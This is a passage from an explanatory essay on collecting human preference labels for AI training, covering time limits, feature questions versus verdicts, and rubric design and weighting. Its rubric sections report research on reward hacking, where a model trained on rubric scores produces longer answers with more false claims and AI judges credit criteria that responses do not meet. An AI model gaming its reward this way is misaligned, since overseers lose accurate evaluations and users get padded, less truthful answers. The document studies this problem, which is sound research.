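Response times were no more useful than random numbers, and both made the reward model worse. The method seems to work, since it improved the score when Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement between annotators instead of response times. They suspect that MultiPref's protocol made the times less useful, because the recorded time also covers rating the strength of each preference, judging several criteria and justifying the answers. Times might be more useful if annotators only had to choose between two replies. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of strength, since four people can agree on a preference that each of them holds only mildly.

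A cleaner recording still wouldn't solve the tenant's problem. Xing argues that a developer can use response time to distinguish a close comparison from one whose real difference is hidden. Evidence from the bars can't establish this, because nothing about them was hidden. In the drift-diffusion model, a large difference that is hard to notice can produce the same drift as a small one that is easy to notice, so the annotator makes the same number of mistakes and takes the same time in both cases.

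Using response times to interpret labels can even make the problem worse. An annotator who never thinks about the lease may pick the friendly letter within seconds. A developer who treats speed as a sign of a strong preference would give that label extra weight, even though the annotator was quick only because they had missed the clause.

### Experiments that limit time

A more direct approach is to give people different amounts of time and compare their answers. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) did this with workers on the platform CrowdFlower, who judged whether documents were relevant to a search topic. The researchers compared several kinds of time limit with no limit, and measured quality by the workers' agreement with editors' judgments of the same documents.

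*Crowdsourcing Relevance* (Maddalena, 2017) describes four experiments in which time limits had unexpected benefits. The limits improved the overall quality of the judgments and made them cheaper. The best results came from allowing 25 to 30 seconds per document.

The drift-diffusion model allows for this result if a limit makes people concentrate. Suppose a timer lowers an annotator's threshold from 2 to 1.5 but raises the drift from 0.5 to 0.75, because the annotator stops checking their phone. Accuracy then rises from 88% to 90%, while the average time to decide falls from about 3 minutes to 1.6. Annotators also don't necessarily take longer without a limit. A worker on flat pay can rush through an untimed task, and one who sees a 30-second allowance might even conclude that the task deserves 30 seconds.

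In 2016 a team led by Ranjay Krishna went much further and showed workers images so quickly that mistakes were inevitable. The workers pressed a key when they saw a target, such as a particular kind of object, and the researchers used the timing of the keypresses to estimate which image each worker had reacted to. Each worker saw the images in a different random order, so that mistaken keypresses wouldn't all fall on the same neighboring image. Combining the responses often made labeling about ten times as fast as ordinary majority voting.

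These experiments are good evidence that short limits can work and that researchers can average out the resulting errors. But neither used AI preference data, and in both tasks the features people notice first usually lead them to the right answer. A glance at a photo usually reveals whether it contains a dog, and a document's title and opening often show whether it is about the search topic. Christiano and colleagues' short clips of backflips worked for the same reason. But when a confident letter overlooks a termination clause, what the annotator notices first favors the wrong reply.

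Testing for that would require replies to real requests. Researchers could have three groups of annotators judge the same pairs, each with a different time limit: one minute, five minutes or half an hour. If haste only adds noise, the share of annotators choosing the half-hour group's favorite should fall towards 50% as the limit shortens, and drop below 50% only by chance. If haste makes people rely on different features, most annotators with less time should prefer the other reply in some pairs, especially those where the half-hour group's favorite is shorter, plainer or less confident.

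With 100 annotators per group, a 31% share, as in the tenant's example, would be easy to distinguish from an even split. The researchers would also have to pay for the full half hour and give annotators a reason to use it. Otherwise, annotators given half an hour might finish as quickly as those given less.

Xing's case studies don't include an experiment like this, so the claim that haste shifts preference labels towards superficial features is based on theory and indirect evidence. The theory is plausible, but it doesn't predict how often haste would change the majority's choice. If the worse response doesn't look better at first glance in most pairs, developers may lose little by hurrying annotators.

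Developers can still decide where more time is likely to help. Because the number of labels needed grows with 1/β², raising attention from 0.1 to 0.3 makes each label as informative as about nine hurried ones, so the extra time is worthwhile if each label costs less than nine times as much. Xing recommends being especially suspicious of near-even splits on safety questions, because annotators may have missed a serious difference. Sending those pairs to people with more time is sensible, but it would miss the tenant's case, where hurried annotators favor the letter by more than two to one. To catch such cases, the developer would also have to give slower annotators a random sample of the pairs that look settled.

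## Asking about features instead of asking for a verdict

Annotators answer only the question they are asked, even when they have plenty of time. Splitting a judgment by criteria often means asking them to describe a reply ("Does this reply contain legal advice?") instead of judging it ("Is this reply acceptable?"). The developer then derives the verdict from the descriptions, which seems safe if a clear rule connects them.

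Suppose the tenant's assistant has a rule against giving legal advice. An annotator asked whether reply A contains legal advice may well say yes, since it tells the tenant to check her lease for a termination clause. But the same annotator might say no if asked whether reply A breaks the rule, because nobody meant the rule to stop tenants from reading their own leases. A developer who collects only descriptions of the replies and applies the rule mechanically would train the assistant to leave out its best advice.

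### Describing an item and judging it

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether descriptions and verdicts agree. Their experiment was about rule-breaking and used no AI preference data. They made up four rules, each broken by any item with at least one of three features.

| Setting | Features that break the rule |
|---|---|
| Clothing at an office or school | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
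| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive |
| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

Each setting had 2,000 photos or comments. One group of crowd workers, the describers, said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a describer's yes to any feature as finding a violation. Another group, the judges, read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and marked which features justified their answer. Twenty people from each group labeled every item, and 3,373 people took part.

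The describers found more violations than the other group in every setting, although the rules implied that both groups should find them equally often. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups' labels differed significantly on 38% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Among meals on which the describers disagreed substantially with each other, the two groups' labels differed significantly on 63%.

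The discursive dilemma can't explain the gap, because the researchers applied the rule to each describer's answers before averaging them.

Some of the gap could arise because describers had three chances to say yes, and one yes was enough to count as a violation. If people mistakenly see each feature 5% of the time in an item that has none of them, 14% of describers will appear to find a violation, compared with 5% of judges who make a single mistake at the same rate. But judges also marked individual features less often than describers did, for 11 of the 12 features. This evidence is limited, because a judge who had just excused an item would seem inconsistent if they then marked a forbidden feature. Stronger evidence comes from judges who marked features before giving a verdict. They reached much the same verdicts as judges who marked them afterwards, so going through the features one by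 one didn't make them noticeably harsher.

The gap apparently came from the question people had to answer, since missing context doesn't explain it either. Another group of describers knew the setting, for example that the clothes had to suit an office or school, but not the rule. Their labels still differed significantly from the judges'. For meals and dogs, their labels didn't differ significantly from those of describers who knew nothing about the setting.

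Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them on judges' verdicts about new items. Models trained on descriptions were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items as violations. The loss in accuracy was about the same as that from adding 20% to 40% label noise or removing 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching a small model from descriptions to verdicts raised accuracy by 5.5%, while using a larger model raised it by 2.1%. Results on comments varied a lot between training runs, however. A reward model trained on descriptions would presumably be too harsh in the same way.

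The test assumes that the judges were right. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that they were, because an automated system should reach the decisions people reach, but they leave open whether people should settle the facts first or start with a verdict. If a school really wants to ban every meal without a full serving of vegetables, the descriptions are the better labels. The size of the gap also depends on the items. The researchers picked photos and comments that arguably had at least one forbidden feature, and a random sample would contain fewer close calls.

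### Why people excuse what matches the wording

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that judges gave items the benefit of the doubt. A mistaken description only gets a fact wrong, while a mistaken verdict may harm somebody. Let p be an annotator's estimate of the chance that a forbidden feature is present, and suppose that wrongly finding a violation is c times as bad as missing one. The annotator does best to find a violation only if

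p > c / (1 + c)

If wrongly finding a violation is as bad as missing one, the cutoff for finding a violation is 50%, which is also the natural cutoff for a description. If a wrongful finding is twice as bad, the cutoff rises to 67%. An annotator who thinks there is a 60% chance that a skirt counts as short will then describe it as short but not find a violation. If annotators' estimates are spread evenly between 40% and 80%, three quarters of them will call the skirt short but only a third will find a violation.

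The results don't fit this explanation perfectly. People who were afraid of wronging somebody should have been most lenient about other people's clothes and comments, but the gap was larger for meals and dogs, even though a harsh verdict on a meal seems unlikely to hurt anyone much.

People may also interpret a rule in light of its purpose. In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued about a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart thought the wording settled ordinary cases such as cars. Fuller asked about a working army truck that some residents want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it wouldn't endanger anyone in the park.

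Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) studied this debate experimentally in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*. In one experiment, 272 volunteers considered a restaurant that had banned dogs to stop them bothering customers. The cases included a dog so quiet that people mistook it for a toy, and a taxidermied dog. Across the studies, a rule's wording and purpose both influenced whether people thought somebody had broken it, but wording had the stronger effect. *The letter versus the spirit of the law* similarly argues that culpability depends on both a law's wording and its perceived intention.

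Purpose seems to matter mainly when people approve of it. In *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues gave 127 students on an introductory law course rules with either a decent or an immoral purpose. One rule admitted only trained staff to a power plant's control room, either for safety or to hide inhumane research. Students agreed more strongly that somebody had broken the rule, by about 2 points on a seven-point scale, when that person had acted against a decent purpose. When the purpose was immoral, the increase was about 0.35 points and not statistically significant.

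These results suggest why people might excuse a school meal that breaks the rule as written. A photo of one dish often shows less than a full serving of vegetables, but a judge may think the rule is about children's diets in general. Considering a rule's purpose can also make verdicts harsher, when an item has none of the forbidden features but still does what the rule was meant to prevent. The way Balagopalan and colleagues chose items made such cases unlikely.

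If this explanation is right, a verdict on whether a reply breaks a rule partly reflects what the annotator thinks of the rule. Two annotators who agree on every feature of the reply can then reach different verdicts because only one of them thinks the rule is worth enforcing in that case. Time limits could increase this disagreement. In Flanagan and colleagues' experiments, people departed further from the rule's wording under time pressure and moved back towards it when they had time to reflect. The participants weren't labeling AI output, but an annotator on a short timer is in a similar position.

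### When giving reasons changes the choice

Asking about features may also change the preference an annotator then reports. The best-known evidence is Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), in which 49 students tasted five strawberry jams that trained experts had already rated. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while the others wrote about why they chose their university major. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the correlation between the students' ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.55 for students who had written about their majors and 0.11 for those who had analyzed the jams.

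Wilson and Schooler's other study is closer to preference annotation. They had 243 students choose between college courses. Some analyzed their reasons first, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither, but Wilson and Schooler explain the two results differently. Analyzing reasons can draw attention to criteria that aren't the best ones to decide by. Rating many attributes makes the options seem more alike.

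That evening out might affect a preference label. Suppose reply A beats reply B by 3 points on accuracy and they tie on four other criteria. An annotator who simply chooses may treat the accuracy gap as decisive, while one who has just entered four ties may feel that the replies are about equally good, and the average gap across the five criteria is only 0.6 points. NVIDIA's annotators rate several criteria and justify a score before they choose, so the protocol may help form the preferences they record.

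Later satisfaction is a better test of a preference than agreement with experts, since a student who likes a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) had people choose posters to keep. Those who gave reasons chose a different type of poster from those who didn't, and were less satisfied with it three weeks later. Wilson and colleagues don't treat every change of mind as harmful, and they acknowledge that reflection could make an attitude better informed. They suggest that giving reasons favors whatever is easiest to put into words. An annotator would probably find it easier to justify preferring a reply because it has more examples than because it sounds less condescending.

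The jam study has weaknesses. As The MIT Press Reader points out, the students' ratings closely matched the reasons they gave, perhaps because they thought the experimenters wanted consistency. Most of them also tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions, so they may have mixed them up. In an early version, people who explained their reaction right after each jam agreed more with the experts, but there were only five of them. Annotators can reread both replies, so they should be less likely to mix them up. Wilson and Schooler concluded only that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making".

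A related but bolder claim has held up poorly: some psychologists argued that people make better complex choices after a distraction than after careful thought. In an experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whether they had thought about it or not. In related studies of choices such as which car to buy, researchers added up the importance each person gave to each option's attributes, and most people picked the option with the highest total. This supports additive scores, at least when people supply their own weights.

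### Splitting the reply but keeping the verdict

Features can also help an annotator who still makes the final choice. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on AI preference data. Its interface uses GPT-4 to break two replies into short claims, each with one piece of information. It links similar claims across the replies and fades claims that seem less relevant to the request. Annotators can still see the original text, and they give one overall judgment.

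The 160 participants each made five comparisons with this interface and five with an ordinary side-by-side layout. With the claims, they chose the reply preferred in an Anthropic dataset 66.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% without them. The gain was larger, at 6.4 points, among people who weren't completely certain of their answers. The interface added an average of 18 seconds per comparison.

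The "correct" answer was an earlier annotator's choice between whole replies, so the result shows that splitting up the text helped people agree with that choice. It doesn't show that their judgments, or the earlier annotator's, were carefully considered. The study also used only ten comparisons, chosen so that none required specialist knowledge. Shi and colleagues say their interface isn't well suited to judging the coherence, tone or style of a whole text, which fits the evidence from translation that some faults can't be seen in any single sentence.

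Annotators can also mark features themselves. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four annotators compared pairs of long replies from a small Llama model. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better reply. This took 455 seconds per pair on average, compared with 419 for only choosing the better reply. The difference is small, presumably because annotators have to read and think about both replies either way.

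The developer gets much more training data from those 36 seconds. In each reply, annotators marked an average of 4.7 passages they disliked but only 0.5 they liked. CH-Wang and colleagues had the Llama model rewrite its reply one disliked passage at a time, and treated each new version as preferable to the one before. A pair of replies could therefore produce about ten preference pairs instead of one.

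Human judges then compared the resulting models. The table gives Elo scores, which turn wins and losses into a single scale.

| What the model learned from | Elo score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 1383 |
| Choices between two replies | 1465 |
| Original reply and full rewrite | 1612 |
| Every step of the rewrite | 1634 |

Step-by-step rewrites led plain choices by 169 points, which means winning about 73% of comparisons. This estimate rests on 263 comparisons over 40 prompts, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 4 to 247 points. Training on every step was not significantly better than training on the full rewrite alone.

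The improvement may come as much from the rewriting as from the annotators' marks. Training on plain choices can only teach a model to prefer the better of two replies it already wrote, whereas a rewrite can be better than both. A fairer test of the marks would compare these rewrites with ones the model made without seeing feedback. CH-Wang and colleagues warn that the half-edited versions may be worse than the original if their style or aims no longer fit together. A translation assembled from several translators' sentences carries the same risk.

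CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators agreed moderately on which reply was better, with a kappa of 0.47, but hardly at all on which passages to mark. The researchers reasonably point out that nobody had to mark everything, so an annotator might agree with a complaint that they hadn't made themselves. For the same reason, a developer can't assume that an annotator approved of the passages they left unmarked. A developer that kept only the complaints most annotators made could throw away nearly all of them, as in List's shuttle example.

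### Whose judgment counts

These experiments don't settle which label a developer should use when descriptions and verdicts conflict. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that annotators can play three roles, and that developers rarely say which one they have in mind. Annotators can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They can supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they can have authority, as a representative group whose decisions the developer should follow even if it disagrees.

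Annotators asked to describe a school meal may flag it, while those asked to judge whether it breaks the rule excuse it. If the annotators' job is to apply the school's judgment, the school can overrule the judges whenever they are more lenient than it intended. If their job is to supply evidence about sugar content, the school should ask for descriptions from people who can estimate sugar. If they are parents with authority over the menu, the school can't dismiss their verdict by pointing to the wording of the rule.

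The roles also require different ways of choosing annotators and combining their answers.

| Annotators' role | Whom to choose | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | As error |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Usually as error |
| Evidence about community views | A representative group, or people who know those views well | As information about the community |
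| Authority | A random, representative group | As a dispute to settle fairly |

Meta tested whether annotators agreed with its own team, which makes sense if their job was to extend the team's judgment. If Meta wanted to learn what the public finds offensive, the tests would defeat that purpose by removing people for having different views. Coyne also warns that a company can appear to hand responsibility to the public while the way it selects and instructs annotators ensures that they repeat its own opinions.

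Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separable dimensions and giving each its own annotators, instructions, checks and way of combining answers. The developer largely decides whether the assistant should sound excited or neutral, so annotators can extend the designers' judgment on that dimension. Judging whether a word is offensive requires evidence about community standards. Coyne would let people with authority decide whether the assistant should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. That question has a factual answer, but refusing to give it raises an issue of democratic legitimacy. To support splitting, Coyne cites work by Ivison and colleagues in which labels on separate aspects outperformed overall labels.

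Dimensions can call for different annotators without being separable in the sense that decision theory requires. One of Coyne's examples of a factual question is whether the assistant got a medication dose right. In the earlier dose example, experts in an accuracy pipeline would approve the dose, and nobody would notice the missing question about other medicines unless a different pipeline covered it. Coyne leaves open how to weigh conflicting dimensions, and suggests asking whether that decision, too, belongs to the designers, to people with evidence or to people with authority.

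### Which questions to ask

Factual questions suit criteria that an annotator can get right or wrong without knowing how the answer will be used. For example, an annotator can check whether a reply states a dose, whether the dose matches a reference work, or whether a quotation appears in the source. Some of these checks need an expert, but none requires the annotator to decide how much of something is acceptable.

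Many criteria sound factual but leave the annotator to draw a line, such as "high sugar content", "large" and "obscene", or "verbose" and "harmful" in preference labeling. Where people draw the line may depend on what it is for. For such criteria, annotators should see the rule and say whether the reply breaks it. A developer can still split the work by rule. Coyne describes a DeepMind project that asked annotators about violations of one rule at a time, such as a rule against offering financial advice. Each answer is a verdict on one rule, so somebody still has to decide how to weigh several violations together.

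Annotators need to judge the whole reply to assess its coherence, its tone and, when criteria interact, its overall acceptability. Asking about features as well does little harm if annotators give their verdict first, because the feature questions can't then influence it. Balagopalan and colleagues found that the order of the questions made no significant difference to verdicts about simple rules, but Wilson and Schooler's results are a reason for caution on questions of taste.

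Developers who already have a large set of descriptions can keep them and collect verdicts on a sample to see how often the descriptions imply a different verdict. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend at least testing a model on verdicts from the setting where people will use it, even if it was trained on descriptions. Disagreements in the sample can also expose a badly written rule. If most annotators say that reply A contains legal advice but is still acceptable, the developer has good reason to rewrite the rule before training on it.

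## Rubrics written in advance

Many developers now use rubrics written before anyone judges a response. A rubric often lists a dozen or more criteria, such as a rule against legal advice. The annotator only marks which criteria each response meets, and a formula picks the winner. The rubric's author has therefore already made most of the decisions that the annotator would have made in an overall judgment.

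### From criteria to a score

The rubric's author chooses and words the criteria and gives each one a weight. An annotator or an AI model then marks each criterion as met or not met by the response, and the developer adds up the weights of those that are met. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also divides this sum by the total weight, which keeps every score between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is.

Two authors might write the following rubric for the tenant's request and differ only in the points they assign.

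| Criterion | Reply A | Reply B | First author's points | Second author's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to check for an early-termination clause | Met | Not met | 5 | 4 |
| Includes a letter ready to send | Not met | Met | 3 | 3 |
| Sounds friendly | Not met | Met | 1 | 2 |
| Winner | | | A, 5–4 | B, 5–4 |

The rubric authors rank the three criteria in the same order, and everyone agrees about both replies. Moving one point from the lease to friendliness still changes which reply wins.

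The choice and wording of the criteria can matter even more. If neither author had thought of the termination clause, B would win under any weights. If the first criterion were "mentions the lease", B could get full marks for it with the words "I am writing about my lease".

Marking responses against the criteria still takes some judgment. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined 53,447 cases in which an AI judge gave credit for a criterion and three stronger models all disagreed. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response did not state. In the rest, the judge accepted something related but less specific than the criterion required, such as general advice to read contracts carefully instead of a warning about the termination clause.

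### How splitting a criterion changes its weight

Decision analysts studied the weighting step long before AI developers used rubrics. They often draw a value tree, in which broad objectives branch into specific attributes. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight trees with three objectives and three to six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of a tree. This happened with several weighting methods, but somewhat less when the researchers derived the weights from people's judgments of whole options.

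*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers the explanation that people start by giving every attribute an equal share and then adjust the shares too little. Suppose the person writing the tenant's rubric cares 60% about the lease and 40% about the letter, but moves only halfway from equal shares to those values. With one criterion for each, the lease gets 55%. If the letter is split into three criteria, for its layout, moving date and tone, each of the four criteria starts at 25%. The lease ends up with 42.5% and the letter with 57.5%, so a good letter with no warning now outscores a warning with no letter.

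If this explanation is right, the author could avoid the shift by first dividing the points between lease and letter, then dividing the letter's share. But that may cause another distortion. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) mentions experiments suggesting that people also give an attribute more weight when it is higher in the tree.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen object to drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. Average weights tend to be nearly even, so the objective with the most attributes gets the largest total, even if no individual weighted it that way. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports an experiment in which splitting an attribute could either raise or lower its weight. The proposed explanation is that people's weights mostly reflect how they rank the attributes, and only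 partly how much more one matters than another. That would be a serious problem for the tenant's rubric, where two authors with the same ranking pick different winners.

None of these experiments involved AI preference data, and we can't use them to predict which way a particular author's weights will shift. But the effect is certain when every criterion counts equally. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) avoids imposing one author's taste on everybody by deriving criteria from each user's own history, but it scores a response by the share of criteria it meets. With one criterion about the lease and three about the letter, the letter would make up 75% of the score however much the tenant cared about it.

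Rubrics for the same requests can also differ greatly in length. On one set of medical requests, expert-written rubrics averaged 14.7 criteria, while rubrics from the automatic methods that *Rubricon* (2026) compares averaged between 7.9 and 24.1, depending on the method.

Writing the rubric in advance also makes weighting harder. A criterion's weight should depend on how much the options differ on it, but *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports that people don't adjust their weights enough when the size of that difference changes. A rubric author who hasn't seen any responses has to guess how much they will differ. For example, "sounds friendly" should be worth few points if the replies that fail it are neutral, and more if they are rude.

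### Instructions that change the labels

Annotators can also pick up preferences from their instructions that the writer never meant to express. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets of questions and other text that crowd workers wrote to test language models. On average, 73% of the examples in the workers' instructions shared a simple word pattern, and about 60% of the items in the finished datasets did too. For questions about the duration of events, every example used "how long", and so did 88% of the questions in the test set, although there are many other ways to ask.

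For two of the datasets, Parmar and colleagues compared items that workers wrote with and without examples in the instructions. The main pattern was much less common without the examples, which is good evidence that workers were copying it. These workers wrote text rather than judging it, so any effect on preferences is an inference. But if all the good replies in an annotator's guidelines have bullet points, the annotator may favor bullet points even though no criterion mentions them.

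AI judges provide more direct evidence on preference labels. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of responses with existing human preferences, and had people write yes/no criteria for each request without seeing the responses. AI models then chose between the responses in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human-written one. For three of the models, the table gives the percentage of choices that matched the human preference.

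| AI judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Some judges did worse than chance without a rubric because Zhang and colleagues had selected difficult pairs. In many of these, the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confidently worded.

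In one case, a user asked "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the assistant to notice this and ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so it favored a reply that assumed 3% over one that asked.

The high scores suggest that a few well-chosen criteria can capture much of what people want. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, agreement was 75% with two randomly chosen human criteria per request and 85% with eight. But a senior reviewer had removed criteria that seemed subjective or ambiguous, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that yes/no checks may work less well for creative writing.

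### From physicians' criteria to a training reward

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, uses rubrics that physicians wrote for each of 5,000 conversations. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion has a positive or negative point value and is marked as met or not met by the response. The values range from −10 to +10. A grader decides only whether a response includes a warning, for example, because a physician has already decided how many points the warning is worth.

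Physicians still disagree about these narrow questions. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), a statistical model that accounted for the physician and the criterion left 81.8% of the variation unexplained. About 94% of the cases had only two graders, so most disagreements were one against one. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how often physicians would have changed their own grades.

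AI judges can agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other on whether a response meets a criterion. The three models on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel scored between 79 and 81 against human graders in medicine and science, on a measure where 100 is perfect agreement. These scores don't measure whether the rubric has the right criteria.

*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tests for one kind of gap by comparing original medical answers with versions that contain hallucinations, false statements made up by a model. HealthBench questions had between 2 and 31 criteria. Questions with more criteria produced fewer ties, but when the scores differed, the original was less likely to score higher. Additional criteria helped at first but then stopped helping, presumably because many of them had nothing to do with the false statements.

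Developers such as DeepSeek also train models with rubric scores instead of a reward model's scores. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats checking a mathematical answer as the simplest rubric, with only one criterion. Longer rubrics extend the same training to questions without a single right answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that rubrics can also help where exact checking is possible, and that one project did better when it combined exact checks with rubrics than when it used either alone.

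*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which assistants trained on rubrics followed instructions better than those trained with preference-based reward models. In medicine and science, rubric training did better than training on an AI judge's overall ratings.

People also seem to prefer replies written to a rubric. For *ProactBench* (2026), eight raters compared replies that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written with and without the rubric in its instructions, and chose the rubric-guided reply in 80% of 144 comparisons. One rater chose it only 20% of the time, but spent a median of 20 seconds per comparison, below the 60 seconds the researchers had set as the minimum for careful reading. Without that rater, the share was about 90%. The raters judged which reply they preferred overall, so their choices are better evidence for the rubrics than another rubric score would be.

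### People who write the criteria

Developers now pay professionals in many fields to write rubrics. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a March 2026 article in The Verge and New York Magazine, republished elsewhere under the Chinese title *你可能會是下個目標*. Many had worked for Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers and says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week. Mercor claims on its website to pay an average of $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026). It pays poets $150 an hour, a figure discussed in *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, a Conversations with Tyler interview with its chief executive.

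On one Mercor project, workers invented a request, wrote an ideal answer and then wrote a rubric listing the criteria that defined it. Each task took several hours. Other workers grade the rubrics, and still others use them to grade chatbots' answers.

Writing a rubric this way is much closer to a macro-task than clicking on the better reply is. The author made up the request, so they don't have to guess a stranger's purpose, and they have time to think about what a good answer needs. But one professional's idea of a good answer can then determine every label produced from the rubric.

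A rubric's author may also have to work in a hurry. Most of the workers Dzieza spoke to said their time limits shrank as projects went on. One retail expert had to write requests that would make a model fail, and her target time was cut from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the software that monitored her and asked chatbots for ideas. If authors under similar pressure let a chatbot write the criteria, Zhang and colleagues' results suggest the rubrics will reflect human preferences much less well.

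Because of secrecy, workers usually don't know which company will use their rubrics or what for, though this context could have helped them write the rubrics. Few stay long enough to find out how a rubric performed. In an account featured by Longreads (2026), the screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes being hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026.

Some of the expertise is also hard to write down. Dzieza found an advertisement for experts in North American teenage humor who could "explain humor using clear, logical language". Spangher and colleagues found that humor was one of the areas where written criteria missed the most.

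### Agreement with the rubric or with each other

Yang and colleagues note that raters can agree closely under a rubric because it narrows their attention. In the tenant example, annotators could agree on all six marks, and they would agree just as completely using the second author's points, under which the other reply wins. As with Meta's tests of its annotators, this agreement may show only that they followed instructions.

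The same applies to AI judges. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), scores from judges using the same rubric differed by an average of 0.02 within a model family and 0.04 between families, when typical scores were around 0.87. Following the rubric this closely is partly useful, because neither family favored its own answers, a bias that researchers worry about when AI models judge without a rubric. But if the rubric omits something important, all the judges will probably miss it.

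Yang and colleagues compared rubric scores with overall preferences directly. They had 51 lawyers assess answers to 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnity clause. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers and was told to make each one excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as precision and nuance. Each lawyer used an expert-written rubric to score one answer of each level on some tasks, and on others compared such answers in pairs, choosing the better one.

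| | Rubric scores | Overall comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| How often the answer meant to be better came out ahead | 54% | 67% |
| Correlation with the intended order after pooling | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The correlations make the gap look larger than it is for a single judgment. There were about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each task, and if 17 people are each right 67% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time.

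A more serious problem is that the better answers were usually longer. In 300 additional comparisons, Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer, and they estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance. Without that share of the advantage, the lawyers' 67% in the table would fall to about 56%, barely above the rubrics' 54%. This adjustment may be too large, because a thorough legal answer has to cover exceptions, which makes it longer.

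The rubrics may also have been a poor match for the qualities that Claude varied. About three quarters of the time, the better and worse answers received the same mark on a criterion. The experiment is good evidence that these rubrics missed differences between the answers, but weaker evidence that lawyers recognize qualities that no rubric could list.

Qualities a rubric leaves out matter more once a developer trains a model on the scores. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to answer medical questions, using a fairly accurate AI judge to apply the rubrics. Three stronger models then compared its answers with those it had given before training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of requests when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they judged without them.

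When the three models judged without rubrics, they rated the trained model about 1 point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 2.9 points lower for conciseness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 0.9 lower for factual correctness. Its answers had become much longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

A likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. About 90% of their weight went to this, and less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. Even in HealthBench, the split was 76% to 23%. A rubric's author can list what an answer should mention, but not every false or irrelevant thing it might say. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this evidence is correlational, and both sets of verdicts came from AI models rather than patients or doctors.

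A rubric can conflict with people's preferences without being flawed. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), bankers compared AI-generated work without knowing which model had produced it. In one set of comparisons, the rubric scores matched their views on accuracy much better than their views on formatting. The senior bankers who advised on the rubric wanted this, because they considered technical correctness far more important. The rubric therefore suits a developer who wants senior bankers' priorities. Its scores would be misleading only if the developer presented them as the preferences of bankers in general.

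### Correcting a rubric

The best defense of rubrics is that people can see their flaws. An annotator's choice of the tenant's letter doesn't show that they missed the termination clause, but anyone who reads a rubric can see that it doesn't mention the clause. *ExecRubrics* (2026) argues more generally that a rubric is easier to interpret than a judge's single score because people can inspect each criterion.

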